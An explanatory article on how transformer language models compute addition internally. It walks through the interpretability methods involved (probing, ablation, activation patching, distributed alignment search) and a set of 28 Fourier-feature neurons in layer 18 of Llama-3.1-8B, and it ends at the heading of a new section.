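# Arithmetic circuits in language models: how far they are concentrated in one layer, and how well that predicts targeted gains

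## How a transformer answers a sum, and what "in one layer" could mean

A large language model can complete the text "6+8=" with "14" without writing out any working. It does the calculation internally, and researchers have spent several years trying to find out where. They call the set of parts that produces such an answer an arithmetic circuit. Looking for these circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. Researchers need to inspect and alter a model's internals to do this, so most of the results come from open models of modest size, such as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

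In some of these models, much of the addition seems to happen in one layer out of about thirty, or in a few neighbouring layers. This suggests that targeting that one layer should improve arithmetic. Whether it does depends partly on what "in one layer" means, and different experiments use the phrase for at least four different measurements.

### From prompt to answer

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, the units it reads and writes. Llama-3.1-8B splits "6+8=" into four tokens, one per character, and adds a marker for the start of the text. It then looks up a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. This is the starting value of a running vector at that token's position, which every later part of the network reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream.

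The vectors then pass through 32 layers of identical build. (Some papers count layers from 0 and others from 1, so "layer 18" can mean two neighbouring layers.) Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part, short for multilayer perceptron. If h is the vector at one position, a layer does this:

h′ = h + attention(h and the vectors at earlier positions)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Both steps add to the stream, so what an early layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. Before each part reads the stream, a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size.

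Attention moves information between positions. It has several heads working in parallel, each of which reads from the vectors at some tokens and writes to the vector at another. An MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. In this model, each layer's MLP has 14,336 neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the vector and adds a fixed direction, scaled by that number, to the stream.

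This division limits where the model can compute the sum. A position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so nothing at the token "6" can depend on the 8. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, the "=". An MLP there can add 6 and 8 only after attention has brought both numbers over. In principle, the model could instead compute the sum at the "8" and use attention to move the result to the "=".

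After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at "=" by an unembedding matrix. This gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In Llama-3.1-8B, "14" is a single token, so one pass produces the whole answer. Google's Gemma models split numbers into digits, so one pass produces only the "1".

The final vector is the sum of the token's original embedding and everything the layers added. If the last normalisation factor is held fixed, the logit of "14" is therefore also a sum of contributions, one per component. Researchers call each contribution the component's direct effect. It excludes the component's influence through later components, so it may miss everything done by a layer that only provides inputs for later ones.

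### One pass or hundreds

A model answers "6+8=" in one forward pass, but the usual tests of mathematical ability usually involve longer answers. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve, and MATH-500 contains 500 harder problems from seven branches of mathematics, at five levels of difficulty. Models normally write out their steps, one token per pass, so a single solution may take hundreds of passes. Only a few of those passes have to produce the result of a sum. In the rest, the model writes words, copies numbers from the question or chooses the next operation.

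Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, tested separately how well models set up an expression and how well they calculate it. For a problem about someone who earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, they asked models for the answer, for the expression alone (12 × 50/60), or for the value of the expression when it was supplied. They compared accuracy with and without written steps. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, steps added 64.8 percentage points both on the original GSM8K problems and on evaluating the supplied expressions, but only 15.8 on setting up the expression. So the steps mainly help by splitting a calculation that is too long for one pass into pieces that each fit into one.

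A result about bare sums may therefore fail to carry over to word problems. Errors compound when a solution needs several sums. With five sums, a model that gets each right 95% of the time gets all five right 77% of the time, and one that gets each right 24% of the time almost never does. Damage to a layer can also hurt any of the other passes, including those that read the question. The final score doesn't show whether the model got a sum wrong or misread the question. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) switched off whole layers while models solved GSM8K and MATH-500 problems, and printed some of the resulting wrong answers. In one, Llama-3.1-8B still writes fluent, sensibly ordered steps but turns 20/8 into 4 and 480/60 into 96, which looks like broken arithmetic.

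The format of the test matters too. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports how removing layers from the same model affected its performance on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice maths problems. The losses were moderate and broad, reaching 6 percentage points when early layers were removed and continuing into the middle of the network. Choosing among options may rely less on exact calculation than writing out an answer does.

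Still, *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) suggests that a model represents a sum in much the same way in both settings. They trained detectors of wrong answers on bare three-digit sums in a small Gemma model, then applied them unchanged to written GSM8K solutions, where the detectors kept over 80% accuracy. The test was easier because the problems needed only addition and the prompt made the model write each step as an equation.

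### Probing, ablation and patching

The detectors in that study are a kind of probe: a small model that learns to predict some quantity from a network's activations, the numbers inside it during a run. The simplest form is

prediction = g(W·h + b)

where h is the activation vector, g is a fixed function, and training adjusts only W and b. The network itself stays frozen. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method and its shortcomings. The main one for present purposes is that a successful probe shows only that the information is there. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, it may be a leftover from earlier processing that no later computation touches.

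Sun and colleagues trained probes on the vector at "=" in each of the model's 26 layers to predict the first digit of the correct sum. Late in the network, the better probes passed 90% accuracy on a set of sums of which the model itself got half wrong, so the right digit was often readable in the model even when the model wrote a wrong one. To check whether the probes were adding the operands themselves, the researchers also probed for the operands at layer 5, and could read them with 88% to 100% accuracy per digit. Probes for the sum did badly at that layer, though they would have succeeded there if they had been doing the addition. Their cautious interpretation is that the probes sharpen a partial, noisy trace of the answer.

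The layer where the answer becomes readable also depends on the probe. A probe that read the digit as a position along a straight line failed at every layer. One that read it as an angle, with the ten digits spaced around a circle, did about as well as a small neural network.

Ablation switches a component off. The crudest version replaces its output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over many prompts, and resample ablation with its output on some other prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies between prompts and keep what is constant, such as generic processing of grammar. Zeroing deletes both. If accuracy on sums falls after ablation, the component was necessary for those prompts, given the rest of the network as it stands, but the fall doesn't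 show what the component was doing.

Patching is the most specific of the three. It copies activations from one run into another. Take "6+8=" as the clean prompt and "3+2=" as the corrupted one. Copying a component's activations from the clean run into the corrupted run tests whether they suffice to bring back "14", which researchers call denoising. Noising copies the other way and tests whether the clean run can do without them. Instead of counting right and wrong answers, one can track the lead D, the logit of "14" minus the logit of "5", and score a denoising patch by

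recovered share = (D patched − D corrupted) / (D clean − D corrupted)

which runs from 0 for no effect to 1 for full recovery. Cheng and colleagues use this measure.

A patch can change the answer even if the patched component did no addition. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) warns that a component late in the network has already received the clean output of everything before it. Copying the whole residual stream at "=" near the last layer will therefore produce "14" even if the addition happened ten layers earlier. A component may also change the answer because it carries the operands. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) controlled for this in GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, by patching between prompts with different operands but the same result, such as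 25 plus 7 and 14 plus 18. Patching a component that carries operands should still disturb the output, while patching one that carries only the result should not. At the last token, the effect of the MLPs around layer 20 dropped sharply, but the effect of the attention layers persisted. This suggests that attention brought the operands to that token and the later MLPs computed the sum.

The direction of the patch also determines which components a search can find. Suppose component C needs input from both A and B, like an AND gate. Corrupting either input breaks the output, so noising finds both. Restoring A alone doesn't fix the output, because B is still corrupted. With an OR gate, where either input is enough, noising one at a time misses both and denoising finds both. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds that an automated search that removes components one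 by one can discard one of an AND gate's two inputs if it only denoises. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes patching in both directions and combining the results.

### Four meanings of concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a circuit does its work in one layer or a few adjacent ones. Each method gives the word its own sense:

- The answer first becomes readable at a layer. This is what probes measure.
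- The layer is necessary: without it the model gets sums wrong.
- A small set of the layer's components suffices when the rest of that layer is off.
- No other layer does the same work.

These four can identify different layers, though in a neatly organized network they would all identify the same one. For example, imagine a model with four layers, numbered from 1, that always answers "6+8=" correctly.

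In one version, layer 2 copies the operands to the "=" position and layer 3 adds them. Switching off layer 2 makes every sum fail, although that layer only relays numbers. In another version, layers 3 and 4 both compute the sum, and either one is enough on its own to make "14" the top prediction. A researcher who removes one layer at a time will then conclude that no layer does the addition. In a third, both layers again compute the sum, but nothing later in the model uses layer 3's result, so only layer 4's affects the output. In a fourth, layer 3 does all the addition, but the computation is spread so evenly over thousands of neurons that no small group of them produces a usable answer.

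| Invented case | Sum first readable after it? | Necessary? | Do a few of its components suffice? | Is it the only layer doing this work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay (layer 2) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the work is copying |
| Duplicate (layer 3) | Yes | No | Yes, but so would none | No |
| Unread copy (layer 3) | Yes | No | Yes, but so would none | No |
| Spread over the layer (layer 3) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

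The duplicate and the unread copy give identical rows. Only removing layer 4 distinguishes them, since this leaves the first model's answers intact but ruins the second's. In general, testing the fourth meaning requires removing layers together, which can take many experiments, as a model with 32 layers has 496 pairs alone.

Tests of the third meaning can mislead. If another layer can compensate for this one, keeping any handful of its neurons will appear to be enough, because keeping none would be too. The test is therefore informative only alongside the opposite test, which removes the handful and keeps the rest. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports both tests for 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on addition fell from 95% to 24% when those neurons were removed, but only to 86% when they were the only ones kept in that layer's MLP. Every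 other layer kept running in both tests, so the results show how the work is distributed within layer 18, but not that layer 18 could add on its own.

Testing whether a layer is necessary can mislead if the test only counts right answers. Suppose five layers each add 3 points to the lead of "14" over its nearest rival, and the rest of the network subtracts 13. The lead is 2, so the model answers correctly. Removing any one of the five layers changes the lead to −1, and accuracy on that sum falls from 100% to zero. Someone who tested only one of them might conclude that it did everything, when it supplied only a fifth of the increase. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures such as the logit difference, at least for exploratory work.

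### When damage misleads

Even with a good measure, an ablation can exaggerate a layer's importance. Setting a layer's output to zero gives later layers vectors that didn't occur in training and that perhaps no real prompt could produce, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of the layer's own work. Zero also has no special meaning inside the network. A component whose output hardly varies may serve as a constant that later layers rely on, and zeroing it would then ruin the model's sums even though replacing it with its average would do almost nothing.

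Patching, too, can produce activations that don't occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a small geometric proof. If a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin, then (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural. Copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and well outside the disc. This is often harmless, because the difference doesn't affect what later layers compute. But the unnatural vector can also activate a pathway that is inactive in normal use, and the output may then match the researcher's prediction for the wrong reason.

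The second pitfall works in the opposite direction, because networks partly compensate for damage, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured it in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model, on 1,209 factual prompts such as which sport a named person plays. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts and measured how much each later layer then contributed to the original answer. Some later attention layers contributed more than before. Late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's logit a little, lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, where the effect was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of what the answer's logit had lost, so an ablation there shows less than a third of the layer's direct contribution.

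Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads across several model families and ordinary text. Self-repair turned up widely, but it was partial and noisy. It varied a lot from token to token and sometimes overshot. Part of it isn't repair in any interesting sense. Removing a head usually shortens the final vector, and the last normalisation step then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges every remaining contribution. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, the logit of the right answer changes by

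(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

If a logit is 15, a head contributed 0.5 of it, and the ratio is 1.02, one would expect removing the head to lower the logit by 0.5. The formula gives 0.30 − 0.51, a loss of only 0.21, even though no other component's output has changed. The authors roughly estimate that this mechanism offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They found that zeroing tends to change the vector's length more than other ablations do, and they advise against it.

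None of these measurements concerns arithmetic, so self-repair could be larger or smaller in sums. Ablation is still useful. Rushing and Nanda note that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even strong self-repair seldom changes which ones belong in a circuit. But because of self-repair, we can't infer a layer's share of the work from how far accuracy falls when we ablate it.

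### Breaking, changing and improving

Knowing where a model does addition could support three kinds of prediction. The first is that switching off a particular layer will make the model fail at sums but leave its other abilities intact. The survival of the other abilities is the informative part, because most ways of making a network fail at sums make it fail at everything.

A researcher can also predict which answer will appear. If they copy the right activations from "3+2=" into "6+8=", the model should write "5". Random damage produces wrong answers but rarely a specific one chosen in advance, so repeated successes are good evidence that the researcher has found where the model represents the result. But steering the model to the correct answer on a new problem this way would require already knowing the sum, so it would not be a useful way to solve it.

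The third prediction is how much accuracy will rise. A targeted gain is an improvement that comes from intervening only on the components thought to do the task. To forecast one, a researcher needs to know how many of the model's mistakes start in those components, which neither of the other experiments measures. Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of word problems, and calculation errors explain a quarter of its failures. Perfect calculation would raise its accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. Mistakes may also start after the addition. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, probes could often read the correct digit inside the model on sums it got wrong, so some of those errors may arise when the model turns that digit into output. They did correct up to 11% of wrong steps without spoiling any right ones, but they left the layers unchanged and instead used the probes to flag doubtful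 steps, then prompted the model to try those again.

The relay layer in the four-layer model is the clearest example of the gap. The effect of removing it is entirely predictable, but strengthening it would bring no gain because it already delivers both operands intact.

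## The addition mechanism in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B

The best evidence that a single layer can do most of a model's adding is a group of 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. They set out to learn how the model answers questions like "What month is six months after August?", and whether it does so by moving around a circle of twelve months. They found that it uses the same addition mechanism for months, weekdays, hours of the day and plain sums. The researchers number layers from 0, so layer 18 is the nineteenth of 32.

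Llama answered 288 questions about months, 98 about weekdays, 1,152 about the 24-hour clock, and 10,000 plain sums of two numbers from 1 to 100. It got 97% of the sums right but only 65% to 71% of the other questions. On months, it was always right when the count stayed within the year, but only 55% of the time when the count ran past December. This fits a model that adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and must then work out that month 14 is February, which gives it an extra step to get wrong. If it counted around a circle of months instead, passing December would be no harder than passing June.

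### Where two inputs become one result

The team first patched whole residual stream vectors at the last token position. On the weekday questions, the offset (the "six" in "six days after") arrived there around layer 15, the starting day arrived around layer 18, and the answer was present after layer 18. This patching copies everything at the position at once, so it is too coarse to show what layer 18 does.

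Distributed alignment search, or DAS, copies only part of a vector. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced it because a network need not store one quantity per neuron. They give the example of a tiny network that takes two inputs p and q, each 0 or 1, and has two neurons:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

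h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which happens only if both inputs are 1. If we run it on p = 0, q = 1 but replace h₁ with its value from a run where both inputs are 1, the total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the answer stays "false". It should have become "true" if h₁ stored p. The network does store p and q separately, but along directions 20 degrees away from the two neurons, and swapping values along those directions gives the expected answer every time.

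In Llama, DAS searches for such directions in the residual stream. Let h_o be the vector in the original run and h_c the vector at the same place in a run on another prompt. The swap produces

h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

where the k columns of R are perpendicular directions of length 1. This replaces the part of the vector that lies in those k directions and leaves the rest alone. Training adjusts R, with the model frozen, until the swapped runs give the answers that a hypothesis predicts. Interchange accuracy is the share of new prompt pairs for which they do.

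For example, take a swap from "six months after October" into "two months after April". If the subspace holds the starting month, the model should answer December, two months after October. If it holds the offset, the answer should be October, and if it holds the result, April. Feucht and colleagues trained a separate subspace for each of these on 3,584 pairs and tested it on 512 others, using only prompts that Llama answered correctly. The subspaces had at most 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and 16 for hours and sums. The best results at layer 18 were:

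| Task | First input, just before the MLP | Offset or second number, just before the MLP | Result, just after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The paper summarises the input figures for the calendar and clock tasks as over 95%, though two of the six are slightly lower. After the MLP, the figure for the starting month drops by about 80 percentage points. So after this MLP, the month and the offset can largely no longer be replaced separately, and the result becomes replaceable.

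Both parts of this finding matter because a subspace that held 6 and 8 side by side would also change Llama's answer when copied. Geiger and colleagues found a similar case when they also applied DAS to a model that judged whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". One subspace behaved perfectly as a representation of that relation, but it held the two words side by side. If Llama's subspace held 6 and 8 this way, a researcher could still swap the 6 alone, which mostly fails after MLP 18.

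For plain addition, the swaps before the MLP succeed only about 60% of the time, far above the 0.5% expected by chance but well below the other tasks. Feucht and colleagues describe the two numbers as more "fused" at this point. Attention may write both into overlapping directions, since both are ordinary numbers, or the model may have started combining them earlier. Either way, the evidence that the inputs are combined in MLP 18 is stronger for "six months after August" than for "6+8=".

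Like other patches, a DAS swap may work only through a pathway that is inactive in normal use, because training selects whatever subspace produces the desired output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains that such a subspace can combine two directions, one that tracks the quantity but affects nothing and a dormant one that could affect the output. High interchange accuracy alone can't rule this out, so the case for layer 18 also depends on other kinds of tests.

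### Patching between sums and calendar questions

In one such test, the team copied results between tasks to see whether a result from one would work in another. If Llama answers "six months after August" by computing 6 + 8, then the result of "6+8=" should work in place of the month question's own result. The team copied the results using the combined subspaces of the two tasks, and hadn't trained either subspace on pairs that mixed tasks.

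Patching activations from "6+8=" into a month question should make the model answer "February", whatever the question originally asked. At layer 18, such patches produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time on each of the three calendar and clock tasks. On the month task, they did so about as often as Llama answers comparable questions correctly without patching. The model also converted the number into the new task's terms, answering "February" rather than "14".

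In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into any plain sum should produce "14". Copying between months and sums worked more than 60% of the time, counting cases where the model answered "114" instead. It never answered with a month. Copying from two questions whose answer is March, one with a sum of 3 and the other with a sum of 15, produced different numbers. So at layer 18 the model holds the sum before subtracting twelve, sometimes even when it then names the wrong month.

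A search for the twelve-month circle is consistent with this. Probes found circles of months and weekdays at the token that names the month or day, but couldn't reliably find one at the last position until layers 22 to 25. Llama seems to add first, then convert the sum back to a month or weekday in later layers.

Weekdays fit less well. The researchers expected Monday to be 1, but the patches made sense only if Monday was 5, and results in a related experiment were most consistent with Saturday as 0. They chose these numberings after seeing the results, so the weekday patches are weaker evidence than the month patches. They call this part "messy" and don't claim to know how Llama numbers the days.

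### Numbers as sets of angles

The "114" answers make sense once we know how the model represents the sum. A Fourier feature is a pair of directions in which a number n appears as

cos(360° × n/T) and sin(360° × n/T)

These are the coordinates of a point that goes once around a circle each time n grows by T, the period. With T = 10, the circle is like a clock face with ten marks. 2, 12 and 22 all fall on the same mark, so the angle gives the last digit. With T = 2, even numbers are on one side of the circle and odd numbers on the other.

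Other researchers had found this kind of code earlier. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) describes low frequencies (long periods) that give the rough size of an answer and higher ones that determine it modulo 2, 5 and 10. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B, which is closely related to Llama-3.1-8B, has a separate circle for each decimal digit. Adding 5 to a digit on its circle often changed the model's number to match. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, and a straight line that orders numbers by size. They called the whole shape a helix.

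Adding positions on the line alone is simple, but it was inaccurate when Kantamneni and Tegmark tested it in GPT-J, where the numbers 0 to 99 lie very close to a straight line (R² = 0.997). They added pairs of positions and took the number nearest to the total as the answer. For sums below 100, this was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. Small deviations from the line are enough to change an answer from 57 to 58. Circles with short periods are less prone to this error because they put neighbouring numbers far apart.

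Feucht and colleagues trained probes on Llama to predict the sine and cosine of the sum for every period from 1 to 150. Periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 stood out at the last position. Longer periods gave a strong but diffuse signal, and the team chose 50 and 100 partly because they suit base 10. *Algorithms in a real LLM* (Yudin, 2026) independently replicated the work on the same model and found the same six periods at layer 18, with a similar fit.

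To see how these circles add, take 18 + 4 = 22. Each number gets an angle on each circle, and the two angles add up, starting again from zero after 360°:

| Period | Angle of 18 | Angle of 4 | Total, less any full turn | Remainder it encodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0 |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 2 |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 72° | 2 |
| 20 | 324° | 72° | 36° | 2 |
| 50 | 129.6° | 28.8° | 158.4° | 22 |
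| 100 | 64.8° | 14.4° | 79.2° | 22 |

Each circle gives the sum modulo its own period, and all of them can do so at the same time, so no step requires carrying a digit. Period 20 narrows the answer to 2, 22, 42 and so on, and the longer periods narrow it further. But all six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. That would explain the strange answers after patching from months. Plain sums here go up to 200, and Llama usually gets them right, so it must get the hundreds digit from something else, perhaps a linear component like the one in the helix.

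If period 100 can already tell apart all the numbers below 100, the shorter ones may look redundant. They help the model choose between neighbours. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of a small transformer that learned modular multiplication, gives a formula for the last step, in which the network turns angles into scores. Applied to ordinary sums, the score of a candidate answer c when the true sum is s would be

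score(c) ≈ Σ A_T cos(360° × (s − c)/T)

with one term per period and A_T as its weight. Every cosine equals 1 for the correct answer. With equal weights of 1, the period-100 circle alone would put 22 ahead of 21 by only 0.002. All six together put it ahead by 2.94, and 2 points of that come from period 2, because 21 is odd.

The same formula suggests that the model will tend to make errors of 10, because an answer that is off by 10 falls on the same point as the correct answer on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that when GPT-J answered a sum with a wrong number, the number was exactly 10 too low 46% of the time and 10 too high 28% of the time.

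### Adding angles by multiplying

Adding two angles is easy on paper, but the network doesn't store the angles themselves. It stores their sines and cosines, and must produce the sine and cosine of the total. Two identities from school trigonometry give these:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

Every term multiplies a quantity from one number by a quantity from the other. Weighted sums can't do this. In an older design such as GPT-J's, each MLP neuron applies a fixed curve to one weighted sum of its inputs, so a group of neurons can only approximate a product. Llama's MLPs are gated, which means that each neuron takes two readings of the vector h and multiplies them:

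output = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h) × d

Here g and u are the directions the neuron reads, d is the direction it writes, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero.

Ignore SiLU for a moment, and suppose that attention has brought cos x, sin x, cos y and sin y to the last position in separate directions. Four neurons can then add the angles on one circle. One reads cos x and cos y and writes their product in the cosine direction of the result. A second reads sin x and sin y and writes to the same direction with a minus sign. The other two compute sin x cos y and cos x sin y and write both in the sine direction. For 18 + 4 with period 10, the angles are 288° and 144°, and the four products give

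cosine: (0.309 × −0.809) − (−0.951 × 0.588) = 0.309

sine: (−0.951 × −0.809) + (0.309 × 0.588) = 0.951

which is the point at 72°, where 2, 12 and 22 sit. One layer is enough because the four products don't depend on one another.

SiLU interferes with this because it suppresses negative readings, and half of all sines and cosines are negative. But SiLU(z) − SiLU(−z) = z, so two neurons with opposite signs in both readings can together produce an exact product. Each circle would therefore need eight neurons, except the period-2 circle, which would need only two because its sine is zero for every whole number. All six circles would need 42 neurons.

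Llama's neurons only roughly follow this plan. The team found six neurons for period 5, where the exact version would use eight. One of them, neuron 8887, has a gate that responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, while its other reading responds when the offset is one more than a multiple of five. About 17 of the 28 neurons split the work on the hours task, with one reading for each input. None do on plain sums, where both readings respond to both numbers. Multiplying (cos x + cos y) by itself, for example, gives the useful cos x cos y but also cos² x and cos² y, which other neurons would have to cancel. The team hypothesizes that the split helps because the neurons multiply separate readings, but hasn't shown that they carry out the identities exactly.

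Kantamneni and Tegmark had already proposed that GPT-J uses the cosine identity, but they couldn't isolate the computation. Their account fitted Llama less well than GPT-J, and they guessed that Llama's gated MLPs might have resulted in a different method. The small transformer in *The Discrete-Log Clock* is closer to the textbook version because its attention and MLP together approximately compute both identities.

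For the question "four hours after 18:00", Feucht and colleagues drew each neuron's contribution as an arrow on the circle for its period. No single arrow pointed to the answer, but on periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 the arrows added up to one that pointed close to it. On periods 50 and 100 they summed to almost zero. The four shorter periods can't distinguish 22 from 2, and 02:00 is also a valid time, so other parts of the network must help to produce 22:00.

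### Choosing and removing the 28 neurons

The team picked the neurons by where they write. For each neuron in layer 18's MLP, they calculated how much of its output direction d lies inside the subspace that DAS had found for the result:

ω = ‖Rᵀd‖ / ‖d‖

This score is 1 if the neuron writes entirely inside the subspace and 0 if entirely outside. A random direction would score about 0.06 for a 16-dimensional subspace. Most neurons scored low. The researchers set a cutoff of 0.4 by eye, which left 28 neurons for plain addition, or 0.2% of the MLP. The same cutoff gave 26 neurons for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All of these were among the 28 except one hours neuron, which the researchers left out.

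The 28 fall into groups by period. Each neuron's activity rises and falls as the sum increases, repeating every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and it writes to the circle with the same period. Since the selection looked only at where neurons write and not at what happens without them, removing them is a fair test of their importance. The team did this by setting their outputs to zero. They also tried the reverse, zeroing everything else in that MLP, and a third version in which they flipped the sign of the 28 outputs:

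| Task | Intact | 28 removed | Only the 28 kept in this MLP | 28 flipped | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sums | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Months, offsets 1–12 | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays, offsets 1–7 | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 20.4% | 14.3% |
| Hours, offsets 1–24 | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 16.3% | 4.2% |

Removing the neurons also hurt accuracy on reworded questions. When a weekday question began "Today is…", accuracy fell from 95% to 50%.

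Flipping does more damage than removal because it reverses each group of arrows, which gives the model a strong signal for the wrong answer rather than no signal. Accuracy after removal is 24%, nearly fifty times the chance level, so something outside these 28 neurons still supports a fair number of correct sums.

Some of that support may come from neurons that the cutoff excluded. When only the 28 neurons were left active, most of the new errors came from sums in which both numbers were large. The authors infer that they probably missed some neurons with long periods, which matter more for large sums.

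Two of the 28 neurons respond only to whether the numbers are odd or even. Neuron 10297 fires when one number is even and the other odd, making the sum odd. Neuron 1712 fires when both are even. Their output vectors lie along almost the same line, but the activation of neuron 1712 is always negative, so the two push in opposite directions. Removing just this pair at the last position moved probability from the correct month to its neighbours, as we would expect from the score calculation. The pair doesn't fully compute the sum's parity, because neuron 1712 doesn't fire when both numbers are odd, although that sum is also even.

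### How far this is a one-layer mechanism

Necessity has the strongest support of the four meanings of concentration. Zeroing 28 neurons in one layer makes Llama fail at most sums, and flipping them nearly eliminates its ability to add. Zeroing can exaggerate a component's importance, but these neurons switch between positive and negative as the sum changes, so they are unlikely to serve as a constant. Zeroing thousands of other neurons in the same MLP also did little harm, which is good evidence that a few components suffice within this MLP.

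The layer where the sum first becomes readable is less clear. For calendar and clock questions, the swaps place it at layer 18. For plain sums, the Fourier probes begin to detect the answer at around layer 15. These probes are linear, and no weighted sum of cos x, sin x, cos y and sin y can track cos(x + y) over a full range of numbers. If the probes detect the answer, some earlier layer must already have begun to combine the two numbers, which fits the blurred swaps for plain addition. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, used a stricter standard on Llama-3-8B. Their linear probe had to give the exact answer to problems in all four arithmetic operations. Its accuracy first passed 50% at layer 19 and peaked at 92% at layer 29.

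Feucht and colleagues removed neurons only in layer 18, so they did not rule out that other layers do the same work. In a replication that bears on this more directly, Yudin deleted from the residual stream at layer 18 the twelve directions that his Fourier probes read, a sine and a cosine for each of six periods. Addition accuracy fell only from 92% to 86%. New probes could still find the circles in what remained until he had deleted about 36 dimensions.

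This may still be consistent with the damage from removing 28 neurons, because the two operations delete different things. A neuron at the 0.4 cutoff has only 16% of its squared length inside the DAS subspace, and it may write the same information in many other directions. Removing the neuron deletes everything it writes, while deleting the probes' directions leaves most of it in place.

Yudin then trained new probes at each layer from 15 to 22 and deleted their directions one layer at a time. At layers 18, 19 and 20, this cut accuracy on weekday questions from 69% to about 25%, while at layers 15 to 17 it did almost nothing. He concludes that layers 18 to 22 each hold an independent copy of the mechanism. This doesn't follow, because the residual stream carries forward whatever layer 18 wrote, and the directions deleted at layer 20 may hold that same sum. If the copies were independent,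 the remaining ones should also limit the damage when one is deleted, yet deleting the directions at any one of layers 18 to 20 sharply reduced accuracy. Deleting all eight layers' directions at once left weekday accuracy at 29%, no worse than deleting one layer's. This looks more like a single result passing through several layers. The layer 18 result also conflicts with Yudin's first experiment, where deleting twelve directions at that layer lowered weekday accuracy by just two points, and he doesn't explain the difference. His results do show that some ability to count survives every deletion, since 29% is still twice the chance level.

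Naganna and colleagues tested sufficiency more broadly on Llama-3-8B. In every layer from 16 onwards, they kept a selected set of MLP neurons and replaced the rest with their average outputs. For addition, they needed to keep roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer to bring the score of the correct answer close to its normal level. So a handful of neurons in one layer is enough when all the later MLPs are working normally, but the later MLPs evidently contribute something. They may be turning the sum into an output token rather than doing more addition.

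The layer 18 study covers one model and only questions that require adding. It does not test counting backwards, as in "four months before July", or finding how far apart two dates are, and it does not establish how later layers turn 14 into February. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by the researchers' employer, Goodfire, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete", because steering the answer along the circles required enlarging them to many times their natural size.

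Other models may be organised differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that MLPs 14 to 18 in GPT-J build up the sum together. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* examines a model in which the MLP at the 33rd layer favours even numbers, the MLP at the 45th works modulo 10, and attention layers do most of the modular addition. In a preliminary look at Qwen2.5-7B, which is about Llama's size, Yudin found strong probes at only two of the six periods, 2 and 100.

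## What breaks when a whole layer is removed

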